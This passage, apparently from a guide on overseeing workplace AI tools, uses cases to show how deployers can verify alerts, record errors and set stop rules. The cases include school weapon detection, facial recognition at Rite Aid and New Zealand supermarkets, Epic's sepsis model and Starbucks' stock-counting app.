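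The person who decides how to respond to an alert should also work for the deployer. Montgomery County, another Maryland district, planned a 2026 pilot of VOLT AI, a rival tool. In The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools*, the company's founder says that a person verifies each event before it goes "directly to the school or a 911 dispatch center". The district told families that trained school staff would decide on any response. If the company can contact 911 itself, a mistake by its staff could bring armed police before the school has looked at the picture. At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff passed on a false alarm, and the district's reviewers caught it.

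A cancellation has to reach everyone who got the alert, and it should change the alert itself. Anyone who opened the Kenwood link after 7:06 should have seen the word "cancelled" across the picture, however far they zoomed in. Recipients should confirm that they have seen the cancellation, and the reviewer should phone anyone who hasn't. Phoning is practical with three recipients but probably not with 15. The district cannot reprogram the alerts, but it can ask the supplier to. According to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023), the district's $2.66 million contract with Omnilert runs through May 2027, so the district could make this change a condition of renewal.

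Before officers use force because of an alert, somebody should ask the reviewers whether it is still active. IBTimes UK puts the dispatch at 7:21, four minutes after the principal's report and two minutes before the first officer arrived. The dispatcher could call the reviewers while the cars are on their way, so the check would not delay the response to a real emergency. If nobody answers, the police should continue as if the alert were real. The check applies only when the report is based on an alert, not when a witness has seen a gun.

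This also has to work when the building is nearly empty. The district's reviewers were available at seven in the evening, but the school's officer had to hand the matter to a precinct that had taken no part in the review. An after-hours version of the route should name the people who answer in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, and someone who can cancel alerts overnight if the tool is running. The district should test the route at those times.

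The housing charity could have the same problem with a much simpler tool. Suppose that at 8 pm the tool marks a tenant's message as a gas leak and texts the duty manager, two caretakers and the repair contractor. The manager rings the tenant, learns that she was asking about her gas bill, and cancels the alert. If the contractor misses the cancellation, an engineer may still drive out and force the door open if nobody answers. Under the rules above, only the manager gets the first text. If the manager has not responded within five minutes, the tool texts her deputy and the contractor. Before forcing a door, the engineer rings the duty number to ask whether the job is still open.

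## Facial recognition in shops: verification by two people and records of errors

Shops that use facial recognition depend on a human check much like the one at Kenwood. The software measures the face of everyone who walks in and compares it with a watchlist of pictures of people whom staff have linked to theft or violence. When a face is similar enough to a picture, the software alerts staff, who decide whether to act. If they don't notice that a match is wrong, they may follow, search or ban an innocent customer.

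The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the New Zealand supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island both bought facial recognition software. Foodstuffs had two employees verify each match and kept enough records for outsiders to dispute the system's error rate. Rite Aid did not track its false matches, according to the regulator that sued it.

### What Rite Aid did not test, record or teach

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. No court ruled on the allegations, because the company settled without admitting or denying them. In a statement quoted by Supermarket News, however, Rite Aid disputed the allegations and called the programme a pilot. The company also said, as quoted by The Record, that it had stopped using the software in "this small group of stores"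 before the investigation began.

The FTC alleges that Rite Aid never asked its first supplier whether the software had been tested for accuracy, even though the supplier expressly refused to vouch for its accuracy. It alleges that Rite Aid did not ask its second supplier either, although by then it knew about false matches. An organisation can ask this question without technical access to the software, and a refusal to answer is also useful information.

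Rite Aid told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. Employees uploaded stills from security cameras and photographs from their phones. The company had rules on picture quality but, according to the FTC's complaint, regularly broke them. Its training covered how to use the website and add pictures, and dealt with false matches briefly or not at all. Later software let employees report a "bad match", and Rite Aid required them to, but the FTC says the company never made sure they did.

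In one five-day period, the system raised more than 900 alerts for a single picture, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. That is about seven alerts per store, which a busy manager might not find strange. Another picture, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts in the following months, 99% of them from the Los Angeles area. A weekly list at head office of the pictures with the most alerts would have exposed both faults.

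Rite Aid employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave and called the police. According to the complaint, as reported by CBS News, an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. The FTC also alleges that false matches were more likely in stores in communities where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the software and discouraged employees from mentioning it, so a customer thrown out by mistake would not have known to complain about a false match.

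### The conditions in the FTC's order

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a federal judge signed on 23 February 2024, bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. It also sets conditions for any facial recognition after the ban, and for other systems that analyse customers' bodies or voices for security. Rite Aid would have to:

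- test the system before use and every year, under the conditions in which stores use it;
- record for each output whether staff judged it wrong and what they did because of it;
- review the watchlist every month and remove any picture linked to two or more wrong outputs;
- train operators every year, including on automation bias and on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes.

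The rule works only if someone records which alerts were wrong. Once someone had recorded two of the Bronx picture's alerts as wrong, Rite Aid would have had to remove the picture at the next monthly review, instead of letting it cause alerts for months.

The order also bars Rite Aid from using a system without sound scientific evidence that its outputs are likely to be accurate. Rite Aid must stop using a system if it has reason to believe that wrong outputs risk substantial harm to customers and that changes to its safeguards have not removed the risk in good time. This wording covers more situations than a fixed number could, but it lets the company, which may want to keep its system, judge when a risk is substantial. A retailer that adopts it should add an objective condition for stopping, such as a set number of wrongly accused customers.

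Rite Aid was already bankrupt when it settled, and it filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025. It closed its last stores that October, more than three years before the ban was due to end, so nobody will learn how well the conditions would have worked there.

### The trial in 25 supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island tested facial recognition in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner, New Zealand's privacy regulator, had recommended a trial and held an inquiry alongside it. Signs told customers about the cameras, though only 67% of those surveyed knew their store used the technology.

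Each store had its own watchlist and did not share it with other stores, so one bad picture could not cause alerts across the country. Staff could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable. At first the software raised an alert when it scored a match at 90% or more. Two trained employees then had to verify the match before anyone approached the customer. The system deleted 99.999% of faces within a minute.

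Over the seven months the software made 225,972,004 scans, many of them of the same people, and raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these as matches. The other 534, or three in ten, may include correct matches that staff did not confirm because, for example, the customer had already left, so they can't all be counted as software errors. They still show why a shop should not act on an alert alone.

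New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. It considered the intrusion high, because the cameras captured every visitor's face, but thought the safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level. Warner's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the Office warned this was "not a green light" for other retailers. In its *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the Office could not rule out bias against Māori and Pacific people, because the software came from overseas and had not been trained on New Zealand's population, so it insisted on human checks.

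An independent evaluator estimated that the system had reduced serious harm by 16% and prevented about 115 incidents, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). These figures imply that the 25 stores would otherwise have had about 720 such incidents. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* points out that Foodstuffs had reported only 130 incidents of assault or abuse across all 320 of its stores in an earlier six-month period. The trial may have used a wider definition, or its stores may have recorded incidents more carefully. The comparison supermarkets, which did not have facial recognition, also stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluator had to rely more on changes over time. The system probably prevented some harm, but the exact number is uncertain.

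### Nine wrongful approaches or 117 possible failures

RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that staff approached the wrong person nine times, and twice asked the customer to leave. The inquiry attributed all nine cases to human error.

Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post on a civil liberties website, derives a much higher figure of 117 potential failures from the same inquiry report. She counts up to 13 cases in which staff approached someone without two people verifying the match, or discovered afterwards that they had the wrong person, and 104 cases with inadequate store notes. In 31 of those 104, staff had approached the customer but had not recorded whether the match was right. In the other 73, the notes did not make clear whether the match was right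 or whether staff had approached the customer.

Her total does not show how many innocent people staff accused. Some of the 104 may have been correct matches that two employees checked properly but one described badly. Even the 13 may include people who were on the watchlist but whose match only one employee had checked. Nobody can show that the 104 cases were harmless either. The inquiry recommended better record-keeping for this reason.

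Some cases with clear notes may also be errors. A confirmed match means that two employees agreed, and both may have been wrong. If a customer who resembles a shoplifter leaves in embarrassment without arguing, the record shows a successful intervention. Staff learn of a mistake mainly when the customer stays to protest or can prove who she is.

A usable record needs very little writing. For every alert, staff could enter each checker's decision, whether anyone approached the customer, what happened next, and whether evidence other than the picture confirmed the person's identity. The last entry should include "unknown" as an option, because staff who have to choose between "right" and "wrong" will probably choose "right". The software could keep each alert open until staff have filled in every field, and a shop can ask its supplier for this without seeing how the matching works.

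The missing information also makes it harder to find out whether some groups suffer more errors. Consumer NZ reports that Foodstuffs recorded no ethnicity data, for privacy reasons. Karaitiana Taiuru, an expert in Māori data and AI ethics, conceded that asking customers their ethnicity could offend them, but thought staff could have noted what they saw. Such notes would be rough, and nine known errors are too few to compare several groups reliably. The Privacy Commissioner has since told Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affects match accuracy and stores' responses.

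### Scans, alerts or people approached

How serious the errors look depends on which cases are counted and what total they are divided by. In its preliminary results, Foodstuffs reported one misidentification in 1,747 alerts. Consumer NZ counted five, because in four other cases staff had established the customer's identity only after speaking to them. Foodstuffs also said that staff had spoken to only half of the people who set off an alert. Five errors among about 875 people is one in 175, ten times the rate implied by the company's figures.

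The table repeats this calculation with the final total of 1,742 alerts. It assumes that staff again approached half of the people concerned, or 871.

| Cases counted | Per scan | Per alert | Per person approached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 wrongful approaches | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 194 | 1 in 97 |
| Up to 13 known failures of verification | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 134 | 1 in 67 |
| 117 possible failures | 1 in 1.9 million | 1 in 15 | 1 in 7 |

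The bottom right figure is a worst case because it assumes that staff approached all 117 people. Even the lowest estimate, one in 97, is reason enough for an employee to speak politely to someone the system has flagged.

Dividing the number of wrongful approaches by the number of scans gives a shopper a rough idea of her chance of being wrongly approached on a given visit. It is a poor measure of the checks, because almost all scans produce no alert and the rate falls whenever the cameras scan more people. Dividing by alerts shows how often the software and staff together get it wrong after somebody is flagged. The rate per person approached is the one that matters to an employee about to approach a customer. A shop should publish all the counts so that readers can calculate each rate.

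The invented housing charity faces the same choice. Suppose its tool sorts 4,000 requests in a month, including 40 that report gas leaks, and marks two of those 40 as routine. The supplier could truthfully report one missed leak per 2,000 requests. But the tool misses one in 20 reported leaks, and the charity should use that figure when it decides whether to let the tool sort such messages. Staff can estimate the figure by checking a sample, as the section after next explains.

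There is no denominator to show whether the supermarkets would have made fewer mistakes without the software. Guards who rely on memory also stop the wrong people, and Foodstuffs says it bought the system partly because memory is fallible. But Sagen quotes the evaluator as saying that facial recognition most likely increased false approaches, because staff approached more people overall. The software could therefore make each approach more accurate and still lead staff to stop more innocent customers.

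### A wrong match at a supermarket in Rotorua

The best-known error occurred at the New World Westend supermarket in Rotorua, where staff mistook a Māori woman for a person on the watchlist and banned her, although she had shown them identification. In December 2024 she took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which hears discrimination and privacy claims, and argued that the technology was discriminatory.

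The inquiry found four causes for one serious misidentification, including low-quality watchlist pictures, and criticised Foodstuffs for not looking for such pictures before the trial began. The finding of "human error" needs this context, because the employees at the door who made the final mistake had been given a poor picture to compare with the customer's face. Retraining them would not replace that picture, so the next pair of employees would have to use it too.

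After two misidentifications, Foodstuffs raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5%, according to *Facing the future*, a summary by the law firm Simpson Grierson. Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* adds that the company also changed its handling of pictures, its checks and its training, and that no further harmful incidents followed. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Serious errors were already rare, with two in the first few months, so a few months without one could easily have followed by chance. Because Foodstuffs changed several things at once, nobody can tell which of them helped.

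Raising the threshold should reduce false alerts, but the system will also miss more of the people it is meant to find. A shop can monitor false alerts by comparing the share of alerts that staff confirm before and after the change. It will rarely notice the missed people, because they produce no alert.

Staff should have paused when the woman showed identification, regardless of the match score. The FTC's order uses government-issued identity documents as its example of evidence that can verify a match. An identity card cannot always settle the question, because Foodstuffs' watchlist includes a name only if staff have learned it. Without a name, staff can only compare the two faces, and they should treat the customer's denial as a reason to look again. They also need permission to drop the matter without asking a manager.

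### When a second look is independent

Requiring two people to verify a match can greatly reduce errors, but only if the second person can disagree. Suppose the system raises 500 false alerts and each employee would wrongly accept one in ten. If the two make their mistakes independently, both accept only 5 of the 500. If the second simply agrees with the first, they accept 50, the same number as one employee working alone. If the second accepts half of the first one's mistakes, staff wrongly approach 25 customers.

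These error rates are invented, but they illustrate how much the second look depends on the way a shop arranges it. Several ordinary habits make the second person repeat the first one's mistake:

- The first employee says "It's him, isn't it?" and holds out her phone.
- The second employee is a junior who doesn't want to contradict a supervisor.
- Both see the alert and its score before they look at the faces, so automation bias pushes them in the same direction.
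- Both know that the person on the watchlist assaulted a colleague, and are afraid to let him past.

A shop can deal with the first two by having each employee look at the pictures on a separate device and enter a decision before seeing the other's. If either answers "no" or "not sure", nobody approaches the customer. Hiding the score until both have answered would help with automation bias, although they will still know the software has found a match. Fear is harder to remove, and it may be better to choose a second checker who took no part in the original incident.

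Even when two employees decide separately, they rely on the same watchlist picture. If it is a blurred photograph of a woman in a cap, even ten careful people may all accept the same wrong customer. The second employee then needs other evidence, such as footage of the original incident from another angle, a visible tattoo or a known name. If there is none and the picture is poor, the employee should answer "not sure", and staff should take the picture off the watchlist.

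Requiring two checks also means that staff will reject more correct matches. If each employee wrongly rejects one in ten, again independently, the pair will confirm only 81% of correct matches, compared with 90% for one employee, so the shop will let more violent offenders past. For ordinary theft, this is a reasonable trade-off for a lower risk of accusing an innocent customer. If somebody is threatening staff, they should respond to what he is doing and don't need a match.

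If the shop saves both employees' decisions on each alert, it can count how often they differ and judge whether the second check is worth having. Two employees who never disagree over several hundred alerts are either looking at very easy pictures or copying each other. The manager could find out which by mixing in a few pairs of pictures of different people who look alike, much as Kasneci and Kasneci propose planting errors. She should do this in training sessions, so that staff never approach a real customer because of a test picture.

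### The rules in August 2026

Foodstuffs intends to keep using the system, and the privacy assessment it published in August 2026 sets out the current rules. The threshold is now 93%, above the 92.5% the regulator recommended. Two trained employees must agree that the faces are "reasonably identical", and if they don't, staff take no action. Two employees must also approve each new entry on the watchlist, confirming that the person meets the criteria and the picture is good enough. Checking new entries addresses the weakness in the Rotorua case better than another check at the door could. The rules do not specify whether the two employees decide separately.

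Foodstuffs reviews its watchlist entries every three months, looking for poor pictures, excessive false matches and signs of bias. It immediately deletes any entry it finds to be inaccurate or incorrectly added, and retrains the employees concerned. The FTC's order required a monthly review. Three months is a long time for a weekly shopper who resembles someone on the watchlist, so a store should also review a picture as soon as it leads staff to approach the wrong person.

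One of the two ways customers can complain is by emailing a request for removal from the watchlist. They give the store, the date and time of the incident, what happened and why the store should delete the entry. Staff may grant the request "in limited circumstances", and must record the reason for their decision. Foodstuffs audits how stores handle these requests. The process suits someone who admits to an incident and disputes the consequences, but a customer whom staff added by mistake may not know which incident they mean.

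The other route is for customers whom staff have confused with someone else. Stores train staff to use a misidentification process and offer a resolution led by tikanga, Māori customary practice. A tikanga-led resolution may suit someone who was humiliated in public and wants the store to acknowledge it, which deleting a record does not do.

The FTC's order does more to help customers complain. When staff take harmful action because of an output, they must give the customer a written notice with the time and place, what they did and how it relates to the output. The notice must also list an email address, an online form, a postal address and a telephone number. The company has seven days to confirm that it has received a complaint, and another 30 to say in writing whether the output was wrong and how it decided. Foodstuffs' published description of its process includes no such deadlines.

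Deleting pictures quickly makes complaints harder to check. Foodstuffs' system deletes the customer's picture from an alert at midnight, and the record that head office keeps for three years contains neither that picture nor the face measurements. This protects people from surveillance, but if a customer complains the next day, the store can no longer compare her picture with the one it was matched to, unless ordinary security footage still shows her face. Staff could ask anyone who disputes a match whether she wants them to keep the picture until the store has answered her complaint.

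The rules for daily operation do not set a number of errors at which a store must suspend the whole system. Foodstuffs promises to review regularly whether the settings are still appropriate and the system still works, and it can delete individual watchlist entries immediately. Neither measure would help a store whose staff had stopped verifying matches properly, because every entry might be correct.

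A store that suspended the system could stay open, with guards relying on memory and ordinary security cameras as they did before. The evaluator estimates that the system prevented 369 serious incidents between the start of the trial and the beginning of July 2026, or about 13 a month. If 25 stores still take part, switching it off in one of them for a month would mean about half an additional serious incident on average. That risk to staff is real, but small enough for a store to accept while it finds out why its checks failed.

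A workable stop rule might require a supermarket to suspend facial recognition when staff order even one wrongly identified customer to leave, or when more than 5% of a month's alerts lack complete notes. In the trial, 104 of 1,742 alerts, or 6%, had unclear notes, so the 25 stores taken together would have met the second condition. The store manager should have the authority to switch the system off that day. Before she restarts it, head office could require her to show that staff have reviewed every picture on the watchlist and that each pair of checkers has correctly rejected a set of lookalikes.

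## Sepsis alerts and stock counts: staff reports that led to a tool being switched off

Employees who use a tool every day are often the first to see it go wrong, but they can rarely switch it off themselves. In April 2020, nurses' complaints about sepsis alerts led the University of Michigan's hospital to suspend the alerts within weeks. Starbucks workers complained about an app that miscounted milk and syrup, and the company retired it in May 2026, about nine months after introducing it.

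### More alerts for fewer patients

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Treatment works best when it starts early, but the condition is hard to recognise. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sells a proprietary model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

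Before COVID-19, a feverish hospital patient was more likely to have the kind of bacterial infection that leads to sepsis. During the pandemic, many patients had a fever because of a virus, and the sepsis model flagged them too. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, gives this as an example of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives later. The hospital's clinical AI governing committee, which one of the letter's authors chairs, deactivated the model.

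Nurses had reported the excess of alerts, and the hospital paused them between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether alerts had really increased, using records from Michigan and three other health systems:

| Days after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients flagged |
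|---|---|---|---|
| Week before | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 to 34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

The nurses were right about the number of alerts. Compared with three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 43% more alerts in the fourth week, despite having 35% fewer patients. It is less clear whether the alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues call them spurious, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and point out that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left a sicker group of patients. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified. The committee could act without knowing how many were, because even accurate alerts can overwhelm nurses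 who are already short of time.

The table can also be used to test a rule that nobody had at the time. If the hospitals had agreed to review the tool once the share of patients flagged reached one and a half times its normal 9%, they would have reached that level in the third week. Applying the same multiple to total alerts would have delayed the review until the fifth week, because the falling number of patients hid part of the increase. Michigan's nurses got a decision in the fourth week. The figures combine 24 hospitals, and a good threshold is easy to choose after the event, but the comparison shows why a deployer should count alerts per patient, or per request, as well as in total.

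Neither publication describes what clinicians used in place of the alerts. Clinicians still had their own examinations and test results, and hospitals had long screened for sepsis with simple rules based on signs such as temperature and pulse. How much Michigan lost by switching the alerts off depends on how much they had added to these methods.

### What the alerts had been worth

The alerts had probably been adding little. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the Michigan hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The stays date from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), so COVID-19 did not affect the results.

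The researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had begun to treat the patient. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives an area under the curve of 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis. According to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, it missed two-thirds of cases and rarely found any that staff had missed.

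In 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag roughly 190 patients, only 23 of whom would have it. Nurses can see the 167 false alarms and complain about them. The 47 patients with sepsis whom the model misses produce no alert, so a hospital that relies on complaints will hear far more about false alarms than about missed cases.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but was not wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated them from when a clinician intervened. Singh objected that clinicians miss sepsis, so a model built this way learns to recognise the cases they already know about. When a later study found that the alerts were not timely, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that each organisation sets its own threshold and that the researchers had used a higher one than most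 customers did. Epic also said that an updated model gave fewer false positives.

A lower threshold brings earlier alerts, but also more of them. Switching off good alerts can also lead to deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies, in which patients had a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. The studies covered various systems, and the association doesn't prove that the alerts saved patients, but a hospital with a more accurate tool than Michigan's should be slower to switch it off.

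### The revised model

Epic released its revised model in 2022, and hospitals can adapt it to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The area under the curve was 82% to 92%, and the revised model beat the original at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% (at Michigan) to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

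The study also shows that Michigan had gone back to the original model, which raised alerts there until the hospital switched to the new one in November 2024. Finlayson and colleagues had described a decision to "decommission" the original model, and neither they nor Wong and colleagues state what condition it had to meet before it could be switched back on.

The new model's measured accuracy depends on what researchers count, as it did with facial recognition in shops. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a preprint from the Tufts hospitals near Boston, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues report six false alerts for every true one when they count each hospital stay once, and 24 when they count every prediction during the stay. The second count is closer to what a nurse experiences. They used a version that Epic had not adapted to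 those hospitals, so an adapted one would probably do better. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, performance fell almost to chance, because an early false alarm could silence a later correct one.

Tufts ran the model silently, hiding its scores from clinicians. Mass General Brigham, another Boston hospital group, did the same before considering whether to use the model at all. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found that staff there would have to evaluate about nine patients to find one with sepsis, at a threshold that caught 82% of cases. A silent trial lets a deployer learn the normal number of alerts before anyone has to respond to them, and it needs no access to the model. The housing charity could run one by letting its tool label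 requests for a month while staff continue to sort them by hand.

Many hospitals have not switched to the revised model despite its better results. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations used the revised model and more than 100 used the original. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the company dismisses a recent review that put its sepsis model at 65%, on the grounds that most of the underlying studies tested its first-generation models. This offers little reassurance to hospitals that still use the original model.

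### Miscounted milk at Starbucks

Starbucks announced its Automated Counting app in September 2025. Workers held a tablet up to the shelves, and the app counted milk, syrups and other drink ingredients from camera and laser data. Its supplier, NomadGo, said the app was going into more than 11,000 stores and could count with 99% accuracy, up to eight times faster than people, according to Restaurant Technology News' *Why Starbucks Was Right to Pull the Plug on Its AI Inventory* (2026).

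Starbucks published a video in which the app missed a bottle of peppermint syrup but counted the bottles beside it. In January 2026, ten café workers and managers told Reuters that the app often confused similar types of milk or missed items altogether (Cunningham, *Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*). Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington state, later told Fortune that if the app counted more of a product than the store had, the store received too little of it. He also said that the app "got less accurate over time" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*).

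Starbucks replied in January that the app had improved product availability, but didn't say by how much. Even a large improvement would have been hard to attribute to the app, because the company had scaled back a separate automated ordering system at about the time it introduced the app. It was also trying to repair its supply chain. In early 2024, fewer than a third of deliveries to its distribution centres arrived on time and complete. To find out whether the app counted correctly, a store had to count the same shelf by hand. If each of 11,000 stores had done this for ten products a week, Starbucks would have had 110,000 comparisons a week.

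On 18 May 2026, sixteen weeks after the workers' account appeared, an internal newsletter announced that the app "will be retired" that day. Staff would count milk and drink ingredients by hand, like everything else in the store. This manual fallback was unusually easy because workers had never stopped counting other products themselves. Cunningham reports that the company gave standardisation as its reason and did not mention accuracy.

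Complaints therefore probably led to the decision. Starbucks told Fortune that it listens closely to employee feedback, and it showed reporters screenshots of internal comments, so it had some way to collect them. The comments it shared praised the removal. One thanked the company and said "the execution was proving difficult". Starbucks has not published how many complaints it received before May, who read them or how many would have been enough for it to remove the tool.

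Michigan's committee had an easier task in some ways. The change there was sudden, the nurses worked in one hospital, and a group responsible for clinical AI already had the power to switch the tool off. Starbucks had to piece together reports from thousands of stores about an app that was part of its chief executive's turnaround plan. Miscounting oat milk doesn't endanger anyone, so the delay led only to wasted time and missing drinks. But such small problems can last for months because no single one justifies a decision to act.

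### A number that forces a decision

An organisation can avoid this by agreeing beforehand how many complaints and corrections are too many. It should count them per hundred uses, since a busy week brings more of both even when the tool is no worse. It also needs a record of the normal rate, ideally from a silent trial or a carefully checked first month of use.

Suppose staff at the housing charity normally correct two labels in every hundred, which is four of the day's 200 requests, or 20 in a five-day week. If the charity required a decision whenever the daily number doubled to eight or more, chance alone would trigger the rule about one day in 20, and staff would soon stop taking it seriously. Twelve or more corrections in a day would occur by chance about once in five years, and 40 or more in a week almost never, so the charity could require a decision at either of those levels. These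 figures assume that errors are independent. A burst main that floods a whole block may produce ten similar messages and ten identical mistakes, which is another reason for a person to look at the corrections before drawing a conclusion.

When the count reaches the level, the person with stop authority has to decide the same day whether to switch the tool off, restrict it to some kinds of request or keep it running. If she keeps it running, she writes down why and when she will review the decision. Under the charity's other rule, a single gas leak in the routine queue still stops the tool, because no one should wait for 11 more errors of that kind.

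The level has to stay fixed, because if the charity compares each month only with the month before, corrections could rise by 10% every month and double in about eight months without any month looking unusual. Addison describes an app that slowly got worse, as could happen here.

Alert volume needs its own upper and lower limits. If the tool normally marks 30 of 200 requests urgent, the charity might require a decision when the number rises to 45 or falls to 15. The weather alone can cause such a change, so the charity should first check a random sample of that day's labels by hand (the next section explains how large it should be). Finlayson and colleagues list changes in technology, in the people a tool serves and in how people behave that should prompt a closer look. For the charity, these might be a new online form, a newly acquired block of flats, or tenants who have learned that using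 the word "flood" gets them a plumber sooner.

### Complaints that staff do not make

A count of complaints is useful only if people complain, and many will work around a bad tool instead. A worker who sees that an app has missed two bottles may correct the number and carry on. A nurse who has had 24 false alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it. Tuttle and colleagues warn of this disengagement, which looks the same as satisfaction to a manager who sees few complaints.

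The charity should therefore count corrections automatically, if the software can, instead of asking staff to report each one. Dismissing an alert or changing a label should take one click, with an optional second click for "the tool was wrong". If complaints fall while the tool's workload stays the same, a manager should sit beside two or three colleagues for an hour and watch what they do with its outputs.

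Other employees keep quiet because they expect to be blamed. They may have approved the wrong label themselves, or know that their director chose the tool. Addison was unusual in giving his name. The café workers who spoke to Reuters asked for anonymity because they were not authorised to talk to the press, which does not show that they were afraid to complain inside the company.

A small organisation can protect people who report problems with a few written promises:

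- Nobody faces discipline for reporting a concern in good faith, even if the tool turns out to be right, or for an honest mistake that the report reveals.
- Managers do not use the number of corrections to judge an employee's speed or attitude.
- Staff can report to a trustee or another named person outside their line of management, who removes their name before passing the concern on.

The last promise is weaker than it sounds in an organisation of 40 people, where colleagues can often guess who wrote a report. It helps if the log describes what the tool did and leaves out who was using it, and it helps even more if staff see that reporting works. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for clinicians to report a concern, then telling them that somebody has noted it and what was done about it. At the charity, the person who receives a concern could reply within a day, even if only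 to say that she has checked ten similar requests and found nothing wrong.

### Accurate tools that staff dislike

Some complaints have little to do with errors. Addison objected that stores had to rearrange their storerooms for the app, work that would have taken just as long if the app had counted perfectly. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, describes interviews with 21 hospital leaders from 15 US medical centres. They named clinician acceptance as a major barrier and reported more distrust of machine learning than of fixed rules. According to the review, even an accurate model can fail if its alerts reach the wrong person or come at the wrong moment.

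If a deployer counts every complaint towards its stop rule, it may switch off a tool that helps people. The caseworkers in Los Angeles ignored much of the chatbot's correct advice, so their irritation would have been a poor measure of its accuracy. The charity can ask staff to mark each complaint as "wrong" or "gets in the way" and count only the "wrong" reports. A manager can then check a random sample of those reports against the tenants' original messages to see how often staff were right.

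Complaints of the second kind still need an answer, because a tool can't protect anyone if staff ignore it. If repairs assistants dislike getting a pop-up for every urgent request while they are on the phone to a tenant, the charity can ask the supplier to send the requests to a shared list instead. It can then make one assistant responsible for checking the list every 15 minutes.

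## Asylum interview summaries and research screening: stop rules based on checked samples

Checking a sample of an AI tool's outputs picks up errors that complaints and corrections miss because nobody noticed them. A deployer can also decide in advance what error rate in the sample is too high. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research, set such limits for a study of AI tools. The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, checked a sample of the AI summaries its staff use in asylum cases. About one in five failed a first review, and the ministry kept using the tool.

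### Cochrane's conditions for dropping a tool

To write a Cochrane review, researchers screen large numbers of papers for studies on a medical question, then extract data such as the number of patients and the results. *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out a study of whether AI tools can help with this work. The study compares the tools with people using traditional methods across roughly 15 updates of existing reviews. It starts with two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. The researchers analyse the results at intervals and can then remove a tool or add another, and Cochrane keeps the runners-up in a ranked queue as replacements.

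Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job*, lists the results that would make the researchers stop using a tool:

| Measure | Futility boundary: stop if the measured value is | Non-inferiority margin: stop if even the most optimistic estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening: relevant studies that the tool keeps (sensitivity) | below 80% | below 95% |
| Screening of full texts: irrelevant studies that it rejects (specificity) | below 50% | below 60% |
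| Data extraction: wanted data that it finds (sensitivity) | below 92% | below 97% |
| Data extraction: major errors | above 3% | above 2% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | below 57 | below 75 |

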